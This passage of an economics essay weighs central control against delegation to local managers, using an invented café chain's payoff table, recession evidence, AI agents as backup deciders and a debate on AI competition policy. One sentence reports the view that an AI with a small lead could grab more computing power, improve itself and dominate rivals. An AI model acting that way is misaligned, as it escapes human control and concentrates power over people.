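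| Policy | Calm months | Crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local control throughout | −216 | +120 | −96 |
| Delegate when the crisis comes, with no preparation | 0 | +30 | +30 |
| Let managers practice one month a year, then delegate | −18 | +110 | +92 |

In the second row, reorganizing takes six months and the managers have lost half their advantage through lack of practice, so the chain gains 5 a month for six months. In the third row, practice keeps the managers' skills fresh and the chain can switch in one month. If an unprepared chain needed a year to switch, as DuPont did, the crisis would end before the chain gained anything.

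The figures are invented, and the third row depends heavily on whether one month a year is enough practice. Practice may preserve routine skills such as ordering stock but not a manager's relationships with suppliers, who will call whoever normally places the orders. Managers also have less reason to learn if they expect to decide only one year in ten, and those who enjoy making decisions may leave for a firm that lets them.

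Headquarters must also be willing to delegate. Evidence from the Great Recession suggests that firms delegated only slightly more when the crisis hit, and some delegated less. A chain could set a rule in advance, such as giving managers control of orders for a month whenever local sales fall by 30 percent. This works for changes that show up in sales, but it would not help when the builders tell the manager on Wednesday that they are leaving on Friday.

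Keeping control local throughout costs this chain 24 in every calm year. A centralized rival could use that saving to cut prices and perhaps drive the chain out of business before the crisis arrives. Practice costs only 2 a year, so it is easier to defend to shareholders. A firm could also keep some control local more cheaply by dividing authority by type of decision. Plant managers' freedom over products and marketing seems to have helped most in the recession, so the firm could always leave those decisions local and centralize large investments.

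AI agents would make better backup decision-makers than people in one respect, because a stored model doesn't lose its skills from lack of practice. A chain could keep a copy of a model at each café, ready to take over if the link to headquarters failed. But the copy would need current information about the café's street, so somebody would have to keep collecting it, even through years when headquarters had no use for it.

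### Is competition enough?

The Open Markets Institute, which supports the EU's decisions, says Google and Apple control more than 99 percent of handsets in the EU. It argues that without intervention, people could use only those two companies' assistants on their phones. A better assistant from a third company would be of little use if it couldn't take voice commands or open apps.

Others expect intervention to create the larger danger. In City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety*, Adam Thierer compares plans to control AI with those in the socialist calculation debate. He argues that no expert knows enough to decide which risks everyone should accept, and that "alignment" with human values can become a pretext for political control. The Senate draft partly supports this view, because it would move authority from 50 states to one government. His argument applies less well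 to data sharing. A regulator who makes Google share search data needs to know only that rivals can't build the best search engine without the data, not what that engine would look like.

Goldfarb's position lies between these. He thinks competition among several AI developers would limit the power of each, and that regulation permitting open models would add to this competition. Growiec and Prettner are less hopeful that several rivals would last. Software can be copied perfectly and run on all available hardware, so an AI with a small lead might use that lead to gain more computing power, improve itself and eventually dominate the others.

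Even lasting competition would protect only some kinds of dispersal. Ten rival café chains can keep prices down and stop any one of them from dominating politics. But if central control is cheaper, each chain will be under pressure to take decisions away from its café managers, and tougher competition will increase that pressure. People who mainly fear monopoly can reasonably put their hopes in competition, but those who share Myerson's concern that too few people will have any real decisions to make would need something more, such as local governments with real powers or worker-owned firms.
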